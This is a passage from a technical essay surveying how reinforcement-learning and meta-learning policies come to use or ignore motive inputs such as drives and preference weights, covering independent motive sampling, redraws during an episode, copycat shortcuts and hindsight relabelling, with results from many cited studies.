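Meta-learning researchers ran into the same problem with a different kind of input. They train a model to pick up new tasks from a few labelled examples, which it receives before it has to label a new image. The examples resemble a motive variable in that they specify what the model should do with the image, which corresponds to the observation.

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls tasks "mutually exclusive" if no single rule can solve them all, as when one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another does the reverse. This is the same condition as requiring motives to disagree about actions. When tasks aren't mutually exclusive, a model can learn one rule for all of them and ignore each task's examples. The paper defines "complete memorization" as zero conditional mutual information between the model's answer and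 the examples, given the image.

One experiment by Yin and colleagues closely resembles adding a lamp. Two kinds of model had to predict points on a sine wave from a few sample points, with the height of the wave differing between tasks, and both could do this easily. When the researchers added an input that indicated the height, both models stopped using the sample points. In testing, the heights covered a wider range and the added input was random. One of the models, a conditional neural process, then had a mean squared error of 0.91 or higher. Penalizing how much the network could draw from sources other than the sample points reduced the error to 0.11 or lower. The penalty changes the training objective rather than the data, but the result supports the diagnosis.

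A second experiment used images of 50 objects at various angles. The model had to report each object's rotation from a reference position, which the examples revealed. Because there were so few objects, the model could memorise their reference positions instead of using the examples. It did so in some training runs and used the examples in others. The runs that memorised had lower training error, so choosing between the two on training error would have meant picking a run that memorised.

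Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, changed the data instead. They draw a random key for each task and use it to alter the labels of both the examples and the new image, leaving the images as they are. The image alone no longer determines the label, so the model has to recover the key from the examples. If the key is ε and each combination of image and altered label can arise in only one way, then

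H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

Here X is the image, Y the original label and Y′ the altered one. For the rotation task, one version of the key added 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 to every angle in a task. If the four values are equally likely, the key adds 2 bits of uncertainty that only the examples can resolve. This key reduced the mean squared error on new objects from 3.74 to 2.34 for MAML, a standard method. It used four fixed values because continuous noise had made MAML fit the data poorly.

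The cleanest comparison used Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, with five classes per task. When each group of classes always had the same labels, MAML identified 30.2% of images from new classes, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and mixing the groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the same class different labels in different tasks, not from greater variety. Two methods that compare each new image directly with the examples gained nothing from the shuffling alone, because the order of the labels does not affect their predictions.

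Yin and colleagues tested MAML on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, with 20 characters per task and one example of each. It scored 7.8% when each character kept the same label throughout. Rajendran and colleagues got 98.1% on Omniglot using five characters per task, labels fixed within unchanging groups, and early stopping. The set-ups differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but the second result shows that a model can learn to use its context even when training doesn't strictly require it.

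Later work found limits to the remedy. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) argues that random label noise makes a model depend more on the examples but adds no information about the tasks, so the model could just be learning to decode an arbitrary key. A randomly drawn hunger level avoids this problem if the reward depends on the level, because the reward then determines which response is right. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) reports that mutually exclusive tasks suppress memorisation only briefly. After a single step of adaptation to the examples, the memorised answers had almost fully returned. The model was apparently using the examples mainly to work out which memorised answers applied.

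Shuffling labels also isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Nobody can pair symptoms with random drugs just to make the system use the history. Drives have a similar constraint. A designer can vary how hungry an agent is, but randomly making food relieve its thirst would change what the drive means.

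### From an incentive to a learned response

A gap means that a policy does better by using the motive. Whether a network learns to use it also depends on how easy the alternatives are to learn, and on how and for how long the network trains. Hermann and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing two features, one right 90% of the time and the other 85%. When they made the less accurate feature 64 times as strong in the input, deep networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Similarly, if the gap at the junction is only 0.02, a policy could learn to rely on a bright lamp instead of the motive.

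Training seems to make a policy rely on the motive variable more dependably when the gap between performance with and without it is larger. Xu and colleagues trained robot policies on simulated scenes that each contained four of 25 objects, with the one to pick up chosen at random. Without the instruction, a policy could choose correctly only a quarter of the time on average. Four versions of their policy, trained in different ways, succeeded in 88–98% of trials with familiar objects and 56–84% with unfamiliar ones. The data made all four versions use the instruction, but the training method affected how well that carried over to new objects.

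Where there is little or no gap, the outcome is hard to predict. In LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT ignored swapped instructions, Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The two policies differ in design, earlier training and fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The outcome can also depend on the random seed. Rajendran and colleagues trained the same model on the same fixed-label tasks with two seeds, and one run largely ignored the examples while the other used them but still did badly on new classes.

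When two cues both indicate the task, a policy can come to rely on the one it already understood before training. Xie and Alanwar also gave gibberish or empty instructions to the policy they had trained with coloured squares, so that the square was the only usable cue. It completed the task the square indicated in 7–8% of episodes, against 3–6% for a policy that had never seen squares. The trained policy had learned almost nothing from a perfectly reliable cue in 15,005 training steps, which fits their view that the base model already understood instructions. A newly initialised network has no such head start with a hunger input, so this result offers designers of drives little reassurance.

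A network can also encode its instruction without the instruction having much influence on its actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that a linear classifier could identify the current target from activity inside robot policies. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, however, the instruction contributed less to the action than the dominant input, which was either the image or the robot's state. Finding a hunger level inside a network is therefore not evidence that hunger influences its actions. A small contribution can still be decisive, though, so measuring the size of the contribution doesn't replace a swap test.

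Reliance can also fade with more training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies models that can answer either from examples in their input or from information stored in their weights. Its theory identifies properties of the training data that make models start using the examples and later stop. A designer who tests reliance halfway through training should therefore test it again at the end.

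Fine-tuning has similar effects on language models, where the text in the prompt plays the role of the motive. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three fine-tuning datasets and found that few examples required the model to use such text. It argues that this teaches models to give the user's text less weight. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier work by Goyal and colleagues found that training on questions whose answers a model already knows makes it rely more on its stored knowledge. Examples in which the supplied text contradicts that knowledge, which amount to conflict cases, shift the model back towards the text.

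Training can also make a model rely too heavily on an input. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models of several sizes on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with varying amounts of supporting text. Training with more text made the models more accurate when the text supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when the text was missing or wrong. An agent that has learned to depend on its hunger input could be similarly vulnerable to a faulty sensor.

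## What happens when motive values are sampled independently of the world?

If a policy ignores its motive because the observation already reveals it, the most direct remedy is to choose the motive at random. Each training episode then runs as follows:

1. Draw a motive value m from a fixed distribution.
2. Reset the world without using m.
3. At every step, give the policy the current observation together with m, and carry out the action it chooses.
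4. Compute the reward for each step with the same m.
5. Update the policy and start a new episode.

At the junction, independent sampling means tossing one coin to choose hunger or thirst and another to choose the lamp's color. The lamp then matches the motive only half the time, which widens the reward gap to its maximum of 0.5. In any world, the first observation of an episode contains no information about the motive. The pseudo-code in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this order for preference vectors and stores the drawn vector with every recorded step for later training.

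The independence is easy to lose in step 2. If a designer starts hungry agents far from food because hungry agents are usually far from food, hunger and distance from food are correlated again before the agent moves. Step 4 matters just as much, because a random motive that doesn't affect the reward is only noise.

A designer can sample only the starting value of a drive. The simulator sets the battery to the sampled charge, and the charge then depends on what the agent does. An emotion value that the agent computes from its observation is even harder to sample independently, because doing so changes what the value means. A designer could add a random amount to a robot's computed fear and penalize collisions more when the total is high. The policy would then have to use the total, much as the models in Rajendran and colleagues' experiments had to recover a random key, but the total would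 no longer measure only the danger in view. The experiments below used preference vectors, lists of targets, and drives, and none sampled an emotion value.

### How often to draw

De las Heras Molins and colleagues say that preference vectors are typically drawn once per episode. Drawing them less often can fail, even though the draws are just as independent of the world. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a game called Minecart. The agent sees an image of a cart, a base and five mines. It drives out to collect two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The preference vector sets the price of each ore and the cost of fuel. The possible vectors fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. For example, when fuel is very expensive, the best policy is to collect nothing.

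Abels and colleagues randomly changed the weights in two ways. In one, they drew new weights every 50,000 steps. In the other, the weights moved steadily toward a random target over ten episodes, then toward a new one. They measured regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent got. The table gives the average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps. "Diverse memory" means the agent also trained on a second store of past episodes, chosen to cover a wide range of outcomes.

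| Network | New weights every 50,000 steps | The same, with diverse memory | Drifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| Weight input, trained on current weights | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Weight input, trained on current and past weights | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

When weights stayed the same for 50,000 steps, the network that received them and trained only on the current ones did worse than the network that never received them. Abels and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the network adapts to the current weights and forgets what it learned under earlier ones. In terms of incentives, the recent data contains almost a single motive value, so for the moment there is little to gain from reading it. With drifting weights, the same network had a quarter of the regret of the network without the input, which settled on one policy for all weights.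 The diverse memory also solved most of the problem. So what seems to matter is how many different motives the network trains on at around the same time, and not only whether each draw was independent. (Training on past weights as well as current ones is a form of relabelling, the subject of the next section.)

Training on the current, drifting weights reduced overall regret by 44% in Minecart and by 15% in Deep Sea Treasure, where the best policies for different weights are more similar.

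Some learning methods limit how the designer can sample motive values. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) scores each attempt against a group of parallel attempts instead of learning a value function. All attempts in a group must share one preference vector, or the comparison would mix different standards. They also share one sequence of outside inputs, so the policy needs many groups to learn that the same inputs call for different actions under different preferences. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is less restricted. Its agent keeps one vector throughout each episode, but every network update uses newly sampled vectors.

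### Uniform draws and extreme draws

Most of these studies draw preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1. When the distribution's concentration parameter is 1, every combination of weights is equally likely, and lower values shift the draws toward the extremes, where one objective has nearly all the weight.

We can calculate the effect on the incentive by extending the earlier example, in which one action earns 4 for speed and 1 for energy and another earns 1 for speed and 4 for energy. If we add a compromise action that earns 3 for each, a policy that can't read the weights does best by always choosing it, for an average reward of 3.

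| How the weight on speed is drawn | Reward with the motive | Gap | Draws for which the compromise is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Dirichlet, concentration 0.5 | 3.51 | 0.51 | 22% |
| Either 0 or 1 | 4 | 1 | 0% |

Drawing only the extremes triples the gap, which gives the policy a much stronger incentive to use the weights. But the compromise is then never the best action in training, so a user who later sets equal weights is asking for behavior that training never rewarded. *One Policy, Many Styles* uses a concentration of 0.5 for humanoid robots, which lies between these two choices. The group-based method just described adjusts in the opposite direction, toward balance. With a fixed probability, it replaces the random draw with exactly equal weights, which guarantees some practice at that setting.

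### Random draws don't guarantee a response to every weight

The humanoids in *One Policy, Many Styles* had to walk in a given direction while a preference vector weighted five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The simulator drew a new vector for each ten-second episode. After training, the researchers raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95 and recorded how that aspect's score, measured from 0 to 1, changed.

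One study compared several training methods that all used the same random draws of the preference weights. One method added the weighted rewards together before learning, and its scores rose by an average of 0.41 over the sweep. Another estimated the benefit of each action separately for every objective and combined the estimates later. Its scores rose by only 0.21 on average, and its smoothness score rose by less than 0.01. A higher smoothness weight went with a higher smoothness score in 53% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This policy had learned to use some of its weights but almost completely ignored the one for smoothness, even though all five came from the same distribution. However, changing one weight disturbed the other aspects of style more under the first method. In a second simulator, with a different robot, the two methods responded about equally strongly, so the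 first method's advantage is not general.

Ambadkar and colleagues also drew a new preference vector at every reset. On a humanoid task with two objectives, their full method found a range of trade-offs, but it found only one without a term added to the training objective. That term penalizes the policy unless the difference between its actions under two similar preference vectors is proportional to the difference between the vectors. Ambadkar and colleagues interpret the single trade-off as a collapse into one behavior. If they are right, independent draws were not enough to prevent it. But the single trade-off doesn't prove that the policy ignored its preferences, because one result may have beaten the others on both objectives.

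*PCHC* (2026), another humanoid study, adds the drawn vector to the robot's observations. Like the later-combining method above, it estimates returns separately for each objective. Drawing preference vectors at random is therefore common, but researchers still have to check how the policy responds to each weight.

### Language models with reward weights

For a language model, the prompt is the observation, and a set of weights over qualities such as helpfulness and brevity can be the motive. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) writes the model's response as π(y | x, w), where x is the prompt, w the weights and y the response. To sample the motive independently, a designer takes a prompt from the dataset, draws the weights without looking at it, lets the model respond, and scores the response with the weighted sum of rewards. A long answer to a question can then score best under one draw, and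 a short answer to the same question under another.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several ways to give the model the weights. Personalized Soups describes binary preferences in hand-written prompts, and RiC adds reward-related prompts to supervised fine-tuning. Panacea and Conditional Language Policy (both 2024) instead use the weights to alter the network's parameters. Panacea alters those in a small add-on module, and Conditional Language Policy alters those in the attention layers, which combine information from different words.

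Feeding the weights directly into the parameters makes them harder to overlook, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. Suppose people who want brief answers also write brief questions, and the designer pairs each question with its author's weights. Question length then predicts the weight on brevity, so the model can learn to match answer length to question length. A system that computes the weights from the prompt has this problem in its most extreme form, because the prompt determines the weights completely.

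Some prompts state a preference, such as "answer in one sentence", and a randomly drawn motive value will sometimes contradict it. The designer has to decide which takes priority and make the reward reflect that.

### A road map and four rooms

In *Neural Networks with Motivation* (2019), Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues trained agents whose motives changed as they acted. The starting motives were independent of the world in one task and were determined by the agent's path in another.

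In the first experiment, the agent traveled between ten cities connected by roads. Its motive was a list of ten numbers, with 1 for each of three target cities and 0 for the others. Reaching a target earned 5 points and set its number to 0, and each journey subtracted points in proportion to its length. The researchers drew the three targets at random for each of 10,000 training episodes. On 50 test sets, the agent took the shortest route 82% of the time. In a longer version of the study (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021), with more training and 100 test sets, the agent's routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest.

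The 2019 paper reports no control run without the motive input, but the result is hard to explain if the agent ignored it. Different targets require different roads from the same city, and a policy that saw only its position would choose among them the same way every time. The test is weaker evidence about new combinations of targets, because there are only 120 ways to choose three cities out of ten and training must have repeated the same sets many times.

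The other task took place on a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, which supplied water, food, sleep and work. The agent had a drive for each. On entering a room, it received a reward equal to the matching drive, which then dropped to zero. The other drives rose by 1 per step up to a cap, θ. The best strategy depends on this cap:

- An agent that stays in one room receives 0 and 1 alternately, an average of 0.5.
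- An agent that hops between two neighboring rooms at every step receives 1 each time.
- An agent that circles through all four rooms, spending three steps in each, receives 9, 0 and 1 in every room, an average of 3.33. This is the "migration" strategy. With θ at 1, it averages only 0.67, so hopping is better.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with caps from 1 to 100, one network per cap. With the drives as input, the networks found hopping at low caps, a slower version of hopping at caps between about 1.7 and 3, and migration at higher caps. The researchers then trained 41 more networks with the drive input set to zero. The true drives still determined the reward, so the best strategies were the same. Migration was the best strategy in about three-quarters of these runs, but only one network found it. Most hopped between two rooms, and according to the 2021 version, 13 of them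 did worse than an agent that moved at random.

The drives were not independent of the world, because the agent's path determined them entirely. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that the networks relied on their drives. The agent can migrate along a ring of 12 squares around the center of the grid, three in each room. Once it has completed a lap, its position on the ring reveals all four drives, and a rule that gives the next move for each square earns the full reward without using the drives. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the networks without drives had enough information for the best strategy.

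So the drive input helped the networks learn migration, probably because it indicated how much reward a distant room would give long before the agent got there. This doesn't show that a trained network still needed the input. The 2019 paper doesn't report a swap test, which could settle this by putting the agent on the ring, changing its drives, and checking whether it changed course.

The 2021 version comes closer. Shuvaev and colleagues trained one network on caps from 1 to 10, which they set themselves and gave to the network as an extra input. The network used different strategies for different caps and switched between them without further training. Given a cap of 15, which it had never encountered, it circled the rooms with an additional pause, which earned slightly more than ordinary migration (3.36 per step). The cap can't be inferred from position, so the network must have used some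 other input. But raising the cap also lets the drives rise higher, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network responded to the cap or to the drives.

In a third task, the observation revealed the motive in all but a few cases. A network had to predict rewards and punishments from a cue, and its motive input was +1 in blocks of trials with rewards and −1 in blocks with punishments. The cue had the same sign as the motive except in neutral trials, where it was the same in both kinds of block, so networks without the motive input could not tell the two kinds of neutral trial apart. The networks here produced predictions rather than actions, so the task doesn't test a policy.

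### How the correlation returns within an episode

Sampling the motive independently removes its correlation with observations only at the start of an episode. Once the policy acts on its motive, its actions change what it observes, and the new observations contain information about the motive.

In this example, a corridor has food at the left end and water at the right. The agent starts in the middle, and a coin toss determines whether it is hungry or thirsty. It is partway through training and moves toward what it needs with probability 0.8 at each step. The table covers three steps.

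| Steps taken | Average uncertainty about the motive, given the position | Chance that an agent which has only moved left is hungry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 2 | 0.54 bits | 94% |
| 3 | 0.41 bits | 98.5% |

An agent three squares to the left is almost certainly hungry. A policy that keeps going in the direction it has already gone would therefore be correct 98.5% of the time at that square. The correlation grows stronger as the policy improves. If the agent moved correctly with a probability of 0.95, the figure would exceed 99.9%.

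The motive is still valuable over the whole episode, because an agent that never reads it sets off in the wrong direction half the time. But nearly all of that value comes from the first few steps. A policy could learn to read its motive only in the middle of the corridor. It would earn almost full reward, but it would keep heading for the food even if its need changed halfway there.

When the agent reaches the food and eats, its hunger falls. Being next to the food indicated high hunger a moment ago but now indicates low hunger, and the agent can tell the two cases apart by whether the bowl is empty. In the four-room task, the drive for the current room is never above 1 once the agent has collected its reward there. A policy could learn to leave a room because it has just been rewarded there, not because its other drives are higher.

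Memory gives a policy another way to infer the motive. In Yoshida (2025), *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, an agent's energy x changes according to a simple rule:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.05 + 0.12 Iₜ

where I is 1 if the agent eats and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent starts at its target of 0 and eats four times in ten steps. Its energy is then −0.50 + 0.48 = −0.02. An agent that remembered its starting energy and its meals could work out its current energy at any time and would have no further use for the energy input.

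Yoshida's experiment required the opposite inference, from the agent's energy to the location of food. The agent had to choose among three places, one of which supplied food 90% of the time, and the food occasionally moved. It saw only its own energy and, in some versions, its previous action, and it died if its energy strayed too far from the target. Agents that received only their energy did not survive long. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, survived longer when they also received their previous action, and in one example such an agent followed the food as it moved. A comparison agent that also received its previous reward quickly reached the 2,000-step limit. A network can therefore infer hidden facts from a history of drives and actions. Yoshida did not test whether a network would reconstruct a drive that it could no longer see, but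 the calculation it would need is no harder.

A preference vector stays fixed during an episode, so a policy with memory can also infer it from past rewards if it receives them. Suppose an action earns 4 for speed and 1 for energy, and the agent receives a weighted reward of 3.4. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on speed must be 0.8, so the policy can infer both weights after one step. A language model can likewise infer its preference weights from its own text. After writing a terse first sentence, it can continue in the same style without using the weights again.

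### Policies that copy the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a closely related shortcut in imitation learning, which it calls the copycat problem. Experts usually repeat the same action for many steps. In the paper's driving example, a policy that always repeats the previous action correctly predicts all but one of the expert's actions. It scores very well on the recordings but fails when the driver should do something new.

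The paper suggests that the problem arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover the previous action from its observations. This would explain why, in several earlier studies, policies that saw a series of past observations drove worse than policies that saw only the latest one. Hiding the past actions isn't enough to prevent the problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that imitators commonly learn to infer their past actions from the sequence of observations, and that even when a longer history improves a policy, copying past actions often still limits its performance.

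These studies concern past actions and observations, and none of them gave the policy a motive variable. But past actions reflect the motive behind them, so a policy can copy them instead of using its motive variable. For example, if an expert has walked left for ten steps because it was hungry, a policy that copies the last step will keep walking left without using the motive. Drawing a new motive for each recording does little to prevent this, because actions within each recording still repeat for long stretches. The risk is smaller in reinforcement learning, because a policy that only copies its own actions has no good way to choose the first one, but a policy can still read its motive once and copy from then on.

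Several remedies limit what the policy can learn from its past. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), Bansal and colleagues hid a car's past positions in half of the training examples, forcing the network to use other cues. The same paper describes a method by Seo and colleagues that penalizes a policy for retaining information about past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents* trains the policy against a second network so that the policy ignores its previous action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), by Chuang, Yang and colleagues, redesigns the network instead and reports better results than earlier solutions in two widely used simulators.

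For an agent with a motive, these methods would weaken the inference from memory but not the inference from position, because the agent in the corridor has to know where it is to act. Breaking the inference from position requires changing the motive or the position.

### Redrawing the motive during an episode

The obvious change is to redraw the motive while the agent is acting. Suppose each step in the corridor is followed by a 20% chance of a new coin toss for hunger or thirst. Half of these tosses leave the agent's need unchanged, so it changes with a probability of 10% per step. After three steps to the left, the chance that the agent is hungry is 86% instead of 98.5%. A policy that keeps going is wrong 14% of the time at that square, about nine times as often as before, so checking the motive there helps much more.

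However, frequent redraws make the current motive a worse predictor of reward. An agent that is hungry now and needs three steps to reach the food will still be hungry on arrival only 76% of the time. If the designer redrew the motive at every step, this would fall to 50%. The current motive would then not predict which end of the corridor will be rewarding, and the agent would again gain nothing by reading it. Motives should therefore last long enough for the agent to act on them, but not so long that it can always infer them from its surroundings.

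The experiments give little guidance on the best rate. Abels and colleagues' drifting weights took ten episodes to reach each target, so they changed only slightly within an episode. In one version of the humanoid experiment in *One Policy, Many Styles*, the simulator changed the target speed every four to seven seconds but kept the style preferences fixed for the whole ten-second episode. The paper leaves preferences that change during an episode to future work. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched a Tetris agent's preferences halfway through a game, and the agent adapted. However, this was a single demonstration, and a Tetris board may reveal the player's preferences much less clearly than a position in a corridor does.

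For a drive, the equivalent of a redraw is a random shock, such as a sudden loss of charge. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, provide a model with room for one. They write the state of the agent's body and its surroundings together as ζ, and its change over a short time as

dζ = f(ζ, u, t) dt + g(ζ, t) dS

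Here f covers the changes that follow from the current state, the agent's control u, and the passage of time, such as steady energy use. The second term adds random changes, which Laurencon and colleagues use mainly for environmental events such as weather. A designer could also use it to change the agent's energy at random.

Even small random changes in energy would make a policy that tracks its energy by counting meals inaccurate. If Yoshida's agent gained or lost a random amount of energy at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error in its estimate would reach 0.2 after 16 steps, a tenth of the range in which it can survive. To stay close to its target, it would have to read its energy again.

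Shocks also complicate the reward. If a shock takes the agent's energy from 9 to 5 when the target is 10, Keramati and Gutkin's rule gives it a reward of −4 for a change it didn't cause. This adds noise and slows learning. The designer can leave the shock out of the reward, but then Keramati and Gutkin's proof no longer applies directly, because it assumes that each step starts at the same distance from the target as the previous step ended.

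Random starting positions avoid this problem. If some episodes begin with a thirsty agent beside the food and others with a hungry agent beside the water, every position occurs with every need, at least on the first step. Each need can then stay the same until the agent satisfies it, so the reward has no unexplained jumps. Position and need still become correlated as each episode goes on, so short episodes work better than long ones. The designer also has to cover many more combinations of position and need. Even with random starts, a policy that remembers its last few actions can still infer its motive from them, and only changing the motive partway through an episode makes that inference unreliable.

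## Can recorded experience be relabelled with motives the agent did not have?

Random starting positions take many episodes to cover every combination of position and need. Relabelling produces the same combinations from experience the agent already has. The designer takes a recorded step, replaces the motive value stored with it, and recomputes the reward to match. For example, a recording of a hungry agent walking to the food can be relabelled with the reward a thirsty agent would have received for the same walk.

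Algorithms that can use such records usually store many past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each entry has the form (o, m, a, r, o′), where r is the reward and o′ the next observation. Relabelling adds an entry (o, m′, a, r′, o′), in which only the motive and the reward differ.

### When a relabelled step is accurate

The new entry describes something that never happened. An algorithm can still learn from it correctly if three conditions hold:

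- The motive does not affect how the world responds. For a given situation and action, what happens next is equally likely whatever the motive.
- The designer can compute the reward for any motive.
- The learning algorithm is off-policy, which means that it can learn about one behavior from experience that another behavior produced.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) justify relabelling for agents that receive a goal as input by pointing out that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them.

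Preference vectors make the reward easy to recompute. Suppose an agent eats but doesn't drink, so the step earns a food reward of 1 and a water reward of 0. The step is worth 0.1 with weights of 0.1 on food and 0.9 on water, and 0.8 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. To reuse the step for any preference vector, a designer must have stored the two rewards separately, because different pairs of rewards can give the same weighted total.

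The condition that a motive affects the world only through the agent's actions fails more often than it might seem. If a robot displays its fear on a screen, people may step back when the fear is high. Changing the stored fear from 0.9 to 0.1 would then produce a record of people backing away from a calm robot. Similarly, a relabelled energy level would contradict the image if the camera can see a battery gauge, and it would contradict the recorded movement if the motor slows down when the charge is low.

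The lamp at the junction doesn't interfere with relabelling if its color is fixed at the start of an episode. A red lamp beside a thirsty agent may never have occurred in training, but the lamp would have stayed red whatever the agent needed. If the designers had wired the lamp to the battery, a relabelled record could show a color the lamp could not have had.

Q-learning, a common off-policy method, shows why the learner matters. It estimates the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and it moves that estimate toward

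r′ + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, m′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. Nothing in this target depends on why the agent chose a, so a hungry agent's step can teach the network about thirst. Methods such as PPO instead adjust the probabilities of actions that the current policy has just chosen. A hungry agent's actions are not a fair sample of what the same policy would do when thirsty, so PPO can't simply train on relabelled steps.

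### What it does to the correlation

Relabelling can remove a correlation that sampling leaves in place. In the corridor, a coin toss set the motive, but an agent that had moved three squares to the left was still hungry 98.5% of the time. If the designer relabels a copy of each recorded episode by a new coin toss, half of the copies at that square are labelled thirsty. Keeping the originals and adding one relabelled copy of each lowers the share labelled hungry to 74%, and adding four copies of each lowers it to 60%.

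The same change also works against inference from memory. The recorded actions reflect the old motive, so they carry no information about the new one, provided that the whole episode gets the same new motive. (A policy that receives its past rewards as an input could still work out the new motive from them, because the designer has recomputed those too.)

Relabelling can't supply an action that nobody took. Suppose the lamp always matches the motive and the agent always turns left when the lamp is red. Relabelled copies show that turning left earns a thirsty agent nothing, but no record shows what turning right would earn. In reinforcement learning the agent also tries random actions, so some records contain a right turn under a red lamp. That turn earned a hungry agent 0, and relabelling it with thirst changes the reward to 1.

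### Rewriting a drive

Relabelling a drive takes more care than relabelling a preference vector because a drive changes with every step. Let h be the agent's energy deficit and D = h² its drive. Eating one unit when the deficit is 5 reduces it to 4, and the reward, which is the drop in D, is 25 − 16 = 9. Eating the same unit when the deficit is 1 reduces it to 0, and the reward is only 1.

A designer who relabels the first meal with a deficit of 1 must also change the deficit after the meal. If that stayed at 4, the reward would be 1 − 16 = −15, as if the meal had made the agent hungrier. Each later step in the episode then starts from the new deficit left by the step before. The table shows a short recording relabelled this way, in which the agent eats one unit, uses one unit by walking, and eats again.

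| Starting deficit | Deficit after each step | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as recorded) | 4, 5, 4 | 9, −9, 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1, 0, −1 | −1, 1, −1 | −1 |

The designer therefore needs a record of what changed the agent's energy on each step, as well as the reward. The value of relabelling also depends on the shape of the drive. If D were the plain deficit instead of its square, the meal would earn a reward of 1 whether the deficit was 5 or 1, and relabelling one as the other would add nothing for the policy to learn from.

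An algorithm that learns from single steps needs only the rewritten deficits before and after each step. An algorithm that adds up rewards over several steps, or a policy with a memory, needs the whole rewritten sequence. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) rewrites whole sequences for tasks written as logical formulas. It generates several trajectories from one recording by changing the starting internal state, without needing a model of the outside world.

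Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study an internal variable with the same convenient property. Their "stock" combines a starting amount, which the designer can choose, with the rewards received so far, and it follows a fixed rule:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

When γ is 1, the stock is a running total. Its uses include homeostatic regulation, in which the agent tries to keep such totals near a target. One trained agent could reach different final scores in the video game Pong, depending on the score specified through the stock. Because its update rule is known, a designer could recompute the stock for any starting amount.

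Their theory also allows the stock to affect the world, for example by ending the episode when it grows too large. This matters for drives because an agent such as Yoshida's dies if its energy strays too far from the target. When a rewritten energy level crosses that limit, the designer has to end the copy there. If the recorded agent died but the rewritten one would have survived, the designer can't continue the copy, because the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

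The closest working example of a relabelled energy level comes from wireless sensors that harvest their own power. The policy in *Accelerated Structure-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Sensitive Energy Harvesting Wireless Sensors* (2018) takes account of the battery level and the number of data packets waiting. New energy, new packets and changes in radio conditions occur independently of both, so one real observation of them can update the estimated value of every combination of battery level and waiting packets. The paper reports much faster learning, though each step takes more computation. *Fast Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Wireless Communications* (2010) sets out the underlying principle of separating the part of the system whose rules the designer knows from the part the agent has to learn from experience. The same arithmetic applies to a drive, although a battery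 level isn't one in the psychological sense.

If a robot computes an emotion value from what it sees, that value is as hard to relabel as to sample, because no other value is consistent with the recorded scene. A designer could relabel a separate setting for how heavily fear counts in the reward, but that setting would be a preference weight rather than an emotion value.

### From goals to every internal state

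*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kaelbling, who in 1993 proposed keeping a separate set of values for each goal and updating all of them after every step. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate sets with one network that takes the goal as an input and trains on as many randomly chosen goals as compute allows.

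Hindsight experience replay made relabelling popular by taking the new goals from outcomes the agent had reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem it solves with a row of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits or more, it will practically never hit the target by chance, so every attempt scores equally badly. But each failed attempt ends in some pattern, and if the designer relabels the attempt with that pattern as the goal, it becomes a success the agent can learn from. The standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits without relabelling, and with up to 50 when relabelling was added.

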